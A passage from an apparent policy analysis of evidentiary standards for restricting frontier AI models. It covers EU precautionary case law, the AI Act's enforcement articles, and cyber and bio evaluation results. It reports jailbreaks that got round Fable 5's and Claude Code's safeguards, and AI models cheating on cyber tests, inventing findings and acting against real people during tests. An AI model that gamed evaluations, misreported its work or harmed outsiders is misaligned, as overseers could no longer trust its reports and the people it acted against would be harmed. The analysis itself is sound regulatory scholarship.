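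Nobody had proved that this would happen. According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the ban followed a Danish report that acknowledged there was no acute threat in Denmark, because doctors there did not yet use this class of antibiotic. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition also saw no immediate risk there, and thought a full assessment would have to wait for data on how much resistance spreads from livestock.

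In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic feed additive, holding that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious. But the court also held that a preventive measure can't rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that has not been scientifically verified. The Council had more than conjecture, including three studies on the link between the additive and resistance in people. The court also gave weight to the severity of the harm, since resistance is "virtually irreversible" once it has spread. The American court in *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, had reasoned similarly.

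The Council had gone against its own scientific committee, and the court allowed this because the committee only gives advice and has no political responsibility. But an institution that rejects such advice must give reasons whose scientific level is "at least commensurate" with that of the advice. The advice it relies on must also meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The court would not accept a standing committee's analysis as scientific advice because that committee was not independent and did not publish the analysis.

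These rules are less strict in practice than they sound. Denmark had submitted a new experiment on live rats, which the scientific committee dismissed in one sentence without giving reasons. The court excused the lack of a proper opinion because the institutions already knew enough to judge the experiment. In the companion case, *Alpharma*, it upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, although the European Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug's risks. Segnana still thinks the court struck the right balance, since scientists can't decide for society which risks are worth taking.

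The *Pfizer* rules would have made a difference in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. If the Department's own testers already considered the safeguards strong by then, a European regulator in its place could have overruled them only by explaining, in comparable technical detail, why they were wrong or why even strong safeguards were not enough.

### Bayer: restricting a product already on the market

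The litigation over neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, is closer to recalling an AI model, because the EU had already approved the products. In 2012 two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary doses could threaten colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported that three neonicotinoids posed high acute risks to honeybees, for example through dust from treated seeds, but that the data had many gaps. That May the European Commission banned most uses on around 100 crops, with exceptions such as greenhouses.

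Bayer lost its case against the European Commission in the EU's General Court in 2018, and lost its appeal to the EU's Court of Justice in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). Both rulings explain who bears the burden of proof. A company that wants approval for a pesticide must prove that it meets the legal criteria. But if the Commission wants to restrict the pesticide before the approval expires, the burden is on the Commission, according to the General Court's judgment (published on BAILII).

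The Commission can meet that burden without resolving the scientific uncertainty. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the product still satisfies the criteria, and the company must then prove that it does. The Court of Justice also refused to require stronger evidence for products already on sale than for new ones.

An AI regulator could not simply copy this rule. The burden of proof returns to a pesticide maker because the law originally required it to prove its product acceptable, and AI developers usually don't need such approval.

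The courts also had to decide how far the Commission could reason from what EFSA had tested to what it had not:

- **From bees to colonies.** The law protects colonies, but much of the evidence concerned individual bees. Everyone accepted that the two were linked, and nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The courts let the Commission act without that figure.
- **From seeds to leaves.** EFSA had assessed treated seeds and granules but not sprays. The Commission could restrict sprays only if it could reasonably assume a similar risk. The General Court accepted one explanation, that spray falls on the soil and the roots take it up. It found the studies on another route, down through the plant from the leaves, too weak to support the assumption.
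- **From instructions to behaviour.** Neither side had proved how often amateur gardeners misuse pesticides. A survey showed that 34% of people read the label only sometimes or never, and the courts considered this enough to support a ban on amateur use of such toxic products.

To restrict the public version of Heron, a regulator would have to make a similar inference, from a test without safeguards to a product with them. Under the reasoning on sprays, it would need some explanation of how attackers would get past the safeguards. It might show that Heron uses the same filters that attackers had repeatedly bypassed in an earlier model. Showing only that Heron can write attacks would be a much weaker basis for restriction.

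Bayer also argued that EFSA had rushed its assessment and should have waited for new guidance on testing. The Court of Justice replied that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the science is uncertain, and that the Commission does not have to wait for studies still under way. Bayer had several chances to comment on the evidence, but it had no right to delay the restrictions while it ran new experiments.

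The Commission may review a pesticide's approval at any time, even without new scientific knowledge, but it still needs solid and convincing evidence to impose restrictions. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), a Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. The complaint is nearly true, but only of opening a review.

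### Limits on the measure itself

A regulator with enough evidence to act must still choose a defensible measure. The Court of Justice applies the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable and necessary for its aim. If several measures would work, the regulator must choose the least restrictive, and the harm that measure causes must not be out of proportion to the aim. The European Commission accepts that a total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes be the only adequate response.

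Its guidance also says that officials should treat comparable situations alike unless they have objective grounds not to. Regulators can therefore hardly avoid considering marginal risk. If a European regulator restricted Anthropic's model but not the eight others that the company says could produce the same attack demonstration, it would need to explain why. In *TikTok*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court let Congress deal with one company first.

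Precautionary measures are provisional, and officials must review them as the science develops. Under the Commission's approach, how long a measure lasts depends on the evidence, not a fixed date, so a restriction can stay in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The neonicotinoid restrictions of 2013 were still in force five years later, when the Commission made them stricter.

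The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) normally requires scientific evidence for a trade restriction. Under Article 5.7, a country whose evidence is insufficient may still act "provisionally" on the basis of "available pertinent information". It must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time, which depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The agreement does not cover AI models, but the same rule would suit them well. A government would have no good excuse for taking more than three months to compare Heron with a downloadable rival.

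European courts enforce these limits lightly, much as American courts do under arbitrary-and-capricious review. In the Bayer case, the General Court said that a company challenging an institution's assessment of complex facts must produce enough evidence to make that assessment implausible. The court looks more closely at procedure, including whether the institution examined the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and gave adequate reasons.

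### When the maker has to prove its case

Some laws apply precaution by keeping a product off the market until its maker has done the necessary scientific work. The Commission gives drugs, pesticides and food additives as examples. American drug approval shows how much evidence a legislature can demand when it reverses the burden of proof in this way.

Since 1962 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The phrase sets a far stricter standard here than in judicial review. The Act defines it as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims. The company must separately show that the drug is safe.

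Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations define an adequate and well-controlled study. Researchers need a clear objective and a planned method of analysis. They must compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo, and assign patients so that the groups are alike, usually at random. They must also measure the results reliably and limit bias, often by not telling patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court accepted that doctors' impressions of how their patients responded are not enough.

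The FDA has traditionally wanted two such studies, although Congress made clear in 1997 that one may be enough with confirmatory evidence. The second study reduces the risk of approving a worthless drug that passed by luck. If such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600.

Testing a drug takes a long time because each stage depends on the one before. A company usually tests the drug on animals, then on a small group of people to find a safe dose, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands. It has to recruit all these people and wait for the disease to run its course. For example, a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks must last until enough patients in the control group have had one. The human trials commonly take six years or more, and the FDA's review often takes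 most of another year.

An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in six years. A drug company has to show that an effect exists, which a good trial can do, but an AI developer with the burden of proof would have to show that its model can't help an attacker. That is harder to prove, because a tester who fails a thousand times may succeed on the next attempt. The General Court recognised this problem in the Bayer case, noting that proof of zero risk is generally impossible. A law that put the burden on AI developers would therefore have to specify which tests are enough.

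### The EU AI Act, step by step

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without first proving to a regulator that it is safe, though the developer must meet the Act's other duties. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and its powers over a dangerous model increase in stages.

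A scientific panel of independent experts can start the process by alerting the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Suspicion is a low standard, but the panel has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. An alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers but doesn't restrict anything, so weak evidence seems acceptable at this stage.

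The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the Office can't tell whether developers are meeting their obligations.

Article 92 lets the AI Office itself evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives. The text on ai-act-law.eu gives two grounds. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can investigate without an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including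 its source code.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures, including restrictions on a model, where "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies to only one of the three kinds of measure the article covers.

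| Provision | What it allows | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | An alert from the scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk", with reasons |
| Article 92 | An evaluation to check compliance | The information already gathered is insufficient |
| Article 92 | An evaluation to investigate systemic risk | No threshold, but "in particular" after an alert |
| Article 93(1)(a) | Steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54 | "Necessary and appropriate" |
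| Article 93(1)(b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" |

On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can tell a developer to improve its filters, but it can tell the developer to recall the model without either. It is strange for the harsher measure to need less evidence. The Commission might defend the wording by arguing that an emergency might leave no time for an evaluation, for example if a developer refused access or was about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

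In most other cases, a developer would have a good argument against a recall. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so the Commission would have to explain why better filters would not be enough before it demanded a recall. The General Court also describes precaution as a general principle, one that covers public safety, health and the environment. Under *Pfizer*, precautionary measures require a scientific assessment. A court would therefore probably expect evidence at least as strong for a recall as for mitigation, unless the Commission could show real urgency.

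The Act also gives developers a way to avoid a restriction. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A dispute like the one over Anthropic's bypassed safeguards could end with a commitment to install a better classifier. But the Office decides whether to open a dialogue, so developers have no right to one under this article.

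### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Article 93 does not specify how good an evaluation must be to substantiate a concern. The most detailed official guidance is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which calls for evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour. The chapter breaks this down into internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (the result is informative about behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (other testers can obtain the same result).

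Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The code refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, and they propose a level of access for each. The lowest level lets testers only send prompts and read answers, while the highest lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a step change in capability, or where a decision about release depends on the result. A decision to recall a model depends on the result at least as heavily, so the same reasoning supports the highest level of access there.

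Although the code doesn't cover the Commission's own tests, a developer whose model the Commission wanted to recall could fairly ask whether the AI Office had met the standards the code sets for developers' tests. An improvised demonstration that nobody had repeated would fail the code's reproducibility standard, however alarming it was.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The official text of Article 93 shows no changes from this regulation. The new enforcement powers are mainly in Article 75 and concern AI systems, meaning products built on a model, rather than the models themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive supervision of systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. The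 European Parliament says the Office will have all the powers of a market surveillance authority when supervising these systems. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model could therefore face action under the rules for systems or the rules for models.

The powers to evaluate models under Article 92 and to order recalls have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Neither has much of a record yet. The neonicotinoid case took almost five years to reach its first judgment, so developers may wait a long time for a court to explain what "serious and substantiated concern" means.

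### The cost of withholding a useful technology

The best-known objection to precaution is that it overlooks the risks of regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle would forbid every option, including regulation itself, because every option carries some risk. For example, a pesticide ban may save bees but ruin a harvest. France partly lifted its ban on neonicotinoid pesticides in 2020 after aphids spread a virus that caused heavy losses of sugar beet, as Bloomberg's *Bayer Loses Fight Over Chemicals EU Blamed for Killing Bees* (2021) reports.

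European law does not contain the strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the European Commission's guidance, officials should compare the likely consequences of acting and not acting, in the short and long term. Proportionality then requires them to prefer a milder measure if it would work as well. France's exemption from its neonicotinoid ban fits this approach, since it allowed only coated beet seeds and only until 2023.

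The reply is good in principle, but the courts have required little in practice. Bayer complained that the European Commission had reduced an industry study of the economic effects to four bullet points and admitted having no complete overview of alternative pesticides. The General Court considered this enough, holding that the Commission only had to acquaint itself with the likely effects and take them into account, because precise figures are usually impossible when the risk itself is uncertain. The courts also let health and the environment take precedence over economic interests, so a company that can show only lost sales is likely to lose.

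Ranking safety above profit helps much less with an AI model that defenders also use. If a regulator cuts off Heron, the hospitals that rely on it lose protection against the attacks the regulator is trying to prevent. Safety is then at stake on both sides, so the regulator has to estimate how much the model helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A test that measures only attacks provides half of that comparison.

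## What do cyber evaluations establish?

By December 2026, tests had shown that the best AI models can take over a fairly well-secured computer network without human help. This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the results show much less about what an ordinary attacker could do with a publicly available model.

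### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately weak system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its exercises from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Each is self-contained and covers a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The format also reveals that there is a flaw to find, which a real attacker usually doesn't know.

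Other tests use flaws in real software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews about fifteen cyber benchmarks and notes that they mostly measure exploit writing. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows where to look. It can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw, for achievements that range from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses.

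To attack an up-to-date browser, the model would also have to find a new flaw and escape the sandbox, a barrier that keeps web code away from the rest of the computer. But many people install updates late, so an exploit for a known flaw may still work on their machines.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and a run succeeds only if the model completes every step. The model starts inside the network, as if someone had already got past the outer defences. No security staff respond, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, whereas staff at a well-run company might notice the alarms and lock the intruder out.

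### Britain's results

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months before Mythos 5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI made five attempts at each exercise, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

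Results on the cyber ranges changed even faster. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a harder company network that AISI built later.

| Range | Model | Runs completed from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
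| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that later versions of a model can change the findings even without a new release. An official who relies on a test therefore needs to know which version the testers used.

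Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers pay for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models and found that their scores kept rising as the budget grew. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If a government reports scores without the budgets, a court can't use them to compare two models. An attacker with more money might also do better than the score suggests.

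AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and solved nearly all the exercises. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens. Exercises that both models solve can't show which is more dangerous.

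Zero Energy was meant to fix this. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem prevented GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

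The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 runs they completed, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test conditions are a better reason for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. According to Thesis9, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A criminal could afford thousands of attempts at that price, although most real networks would have someone watching at least some of the time.

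### Tests by outside companies

The consultancy Booz Allen tested several models on a network with defences. *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, a report in The Next Web, says that only Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen counted only what it could confirm from the network's logs and ignored the models' own claims. This was sensible, because all five models that AISI checked for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

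Booz Allen tested the models without supporting software, and the article's title indicates that adding a cheap program erased the ranking. If an official restricted only the top model based on such a ranking, attackers might do as well with a weaker model and some extra software.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by a security company in which the model has to find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels look unreliable because both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A legal threshold based on solving "hard" tasks would have the same problem.

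### American results

In July 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It gives comparable scores for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and for three American models. CAISI ran them with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. It allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and one million tokens, on a weighted count, for each capture-the-flag exercise.

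| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview score too closely on the exercises to rank, given CAISI's reported margins of error, but Mythos Preview is clearly ahead on ExploitBench. A government could therefore describe the two models as about equally dangerous or as very different, depending on which test it chose. ExploitBench probably deserves more weight because exploit writing is closer to real harm, but it covers only one browser component, which is a narrow sample of software.

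Later that month, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of another Chinese model, also used ExploitBench. Official testers can evidently run the same test on several rival models and publish the results within weeks of a release.

### Developers' own results

Developers test their models more often than anyone else and report the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a test of the model's ability to exploit part of the Firefox browser. *Firefox 147*, a set of outside notes on the card, describes 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, run without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview gained full control of the code in 72.4% of trials, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

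However, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. According to the companion page, *Section 3*, the figure fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed them. Together, the two figures show that the model can very reliably turn a promising bug into an attack but rarely managed this with less promising ones. In the Heron example, 70 working attacks would be much less alarming if most of them exploited the same two flaws.

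The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much cyber test results depend on which version of a model is tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit writing, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, but it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters detect them and route them to Opus 4.8. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's whole set of cyber tests.

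Under OpenAI's written threshold, a model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hard target from only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, and at first said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI later decided Astra had reached that level. AISI's results are consistent with this ranking, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy and both Astra models always did. But Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges suggest that even a Critical model has limits.

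Developers may soon need new tests to show any difference between models. Mythos completed every task in Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag exercises from 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In June 2026, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench among the new benchmarks with room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on it, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If a law tied its threshold to a named benchmark, every new model might cross that threshold within a year.

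### How much do models help people?

All of these tests measure a model working alone, and none is an uplift trial, which would measure how much a model helps human attackers. Meta ran a controlled uplift study in 2024 for CyberSecEval 3. Sixty-two employees, half of them experts in offensive security, tried to hack practice targets first without Llama 3 405B and then with it. Meta found no statistically significant improvement. That model is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much Mythos or Astra would help.

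The lack of a recent trial matters less for a model that can do nearly everything itself. If a model takes over a network in five hours after one instruction, a novice who can use it gains almost all of its ability. But the novice still has to choose a victim, first get into the network, avoid detection, and use the access to make money or cause damage. A trial would show whether these steps stop most people.

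Unlike evaluations, evidence of real misuse shows what attackers have done to real victims with public versions of models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The attackers got around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. They succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings. Anthropic could observe the campaign unusually well because the model ran on its servers. It could not have seen the same attackers using a downloaded model, so reports like this will miss some misuse.

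Some models have also acted against outsiders without anyone telling them to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave agents internet access and a few acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. The incident is evidence about the models' behaviour more than about their usefulness to criminals. It also shows that a government can lose weeks of evidence when a test goes wrong.

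Critics of the alarm over Mythos have argued that GPT-5.5 matched it on many benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's public launch. Epoch AI partly answers them by pointing out that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The absence of a visible catastrophe is also weak evidence, since GPT-5.5 had safeguards and victims may take months to discover a break-in. Still, it counts against any claim that capability at that level leads to disaster within weeks.

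### What defenders gain

Defenders use many of the same abilities, and there is quite good evidence that they benefit. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations then reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised hacking) in under three weeks.

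These figures don't show how much of the gain came from Mythos in particular. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so companies may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing.

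If older models find most of the same flaws, restricting the newest one harms defenders less, but the case for restricting it is also weaker because attackers can use the older models too. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. Working exploits also help defenders, because they prove that a flaw is real and save time otherwise spent on false alarms.

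Finding software flaws protects people only if someone then fixes them. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether Fable 5 could repair flaws without breaking the program. The model passed the checks for working code in 59.8% of cases but the security checks in only 19.0%. The benchmark is the vendor's own, and Fable's filters may have lowered its score. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government paper on using AI models for cyber defence, acknowledges that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of the real world. Officials who want to know how much a restriction would hurt defenders need more studies of repair as well as discovery.

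### If other models find the same flaws

The June 2026 order followed a report by Amazon researchers that Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, had found software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because the bypass was evidence of a gap in the safeguards, while the comparison with other models was evidence about how much risk Fable 5 added beyond theirs.

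Anthropic's best argument is that an attacker gained nothing. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 also receives the requests that Fable blocks, so even if the safeguards had worked perfectly, the researchers would have got their answer from a model that could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and supported Anthropic's view. She called the work "capabilities defenders need" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

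The government's best argument is that a bypass demonstrated only on an easy task may also give access to more dangerous abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks said the bypass defeated the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. The flaws were also already known, and confirming that a model can find a known flaw is easier than learning what it would find on its own. This limits what Anthropic's comparison can show, but it also makes Fable's success less impressive.

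Anthropic would answer that Amazon bypassed only one of several safeguards. In its account, the bypass unblocked only harmless requests that the filters had been blocking as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its launch. This supports the claim that a broad bypass is hard to find, but it doesn't show how far Amazon's bypass went.

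Officials could have answered that question by applying the bypass to a set of hard exploit tasks and comparing the result with those of Mythos and rival models. CAISI's scores are a rough guide to interpreting the result, although they come from Mythos Preview. If the bypassed Fable had scored about 38% on ExploitBench, the bypass would have given attackers roughly the capability of Opus 4.8. A score of about 57% would have meant that attackers gained most of the capability the filters were restricting.

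The choice of rival model would also have changed the comparison. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its filters off, so the public could not necessarily get the performance behind its 40.7% score. GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4%, but anyone can download it, and it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. An attacker with full access to Mythos Preview's ability would gain about 17 percentage points over GPT-5.5 and about 36 over GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the June order, so even a careful comparison on 12 June would soon have needed an update.

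Anthropic and several other companies have proposed a scale for rating bypasses that would cover most of this. The scale measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would rate low for how far it takes users beyond existing tools. The government would have had to show that it rated much higher for the number of kinds of attack it helps with, but has published no evidence of this.

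### Scoring the evidence on the four links

The evidence that AI models have cyber capabilities is strong. Government testers, outside companies and developers have reached similar conclusions using different tests. For the latest models, the evidence would satisfy a preponderance standard, and probably a clear-and-convincing one, if the claim is limited to weakly monitored networks. There is much less evidence that models can beat an alert security team.

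**The evidence that attackers can reach dangerous cyber capabilities despite safeguards is weak for most closed models.** Capability tests usually run with safeguards off, so they can't show whether attackers would get past them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI watches risky accounts more closely, so the true figure could be much lower. The evidence is strong for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

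Attackers can also reach a restricted model by stealing access. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders got into Mythos in April using information from a data breach. It also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass. If the group did gain access, that would be much better evidence for restricting Mythos than anything in Amazon's report, but the government has published nothing to support the suspicion.

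**Cyber evaluations provide moderate evidence about whether a model adds risk beyond the alternatives, but that evidence quickly goes out of date.** Testers can measure this by running the same hard tasks on rival models, as CAISI does. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A model's lead in a test may therefore disappear within about six months.

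Cyber evaluations provide very weak evidence that a restriction would reduce the risk, because no capability test measures this. The gap between open and closed models suggests that restricting a new closed model might delay attackers by about four to seven months, if its safeguards would otherwise fail and its weights stay secure. Defenders could use those months to find and fix flaws, but only if the order lets them keep using the model. The partial release of Mythos 5 to approved organisations on 26 June fits this reasoning much better than the original order, which took both models away from everyone.

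## What do biological uplift evaluations establish?

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make and release a real pathogen, so researchers test parts of the work, using written questions or harmless substitutes. Cyber testers, by comparison, can let a model attack a whole simulated network. The biological tests show that leading models answer many practical biology questions well and help beginners answer hard ones. Whether this help carries over to the laboratory is much less certain. The largest published laboratory trial found no significant effect, but it was too small to reliably detect a moderate one, and it used models from mid-2025.

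### From knowledge to a weapon

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to choose an agent, obtain or build it, grow enough of it, keep it effective and spread it. They also need equipment and materials, and have to avoid attracting attention. Failure at any stage can end the project, and trying again usually requires working out what went wrong.

A written test covers the planning and some of the troubleshooting, but it doesn't measure whether a person can keep cells alive for several weeks. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down and that people learn mostly by practice. Many experts have seen a lack of this knowledge as the main obstacle for amateurs.

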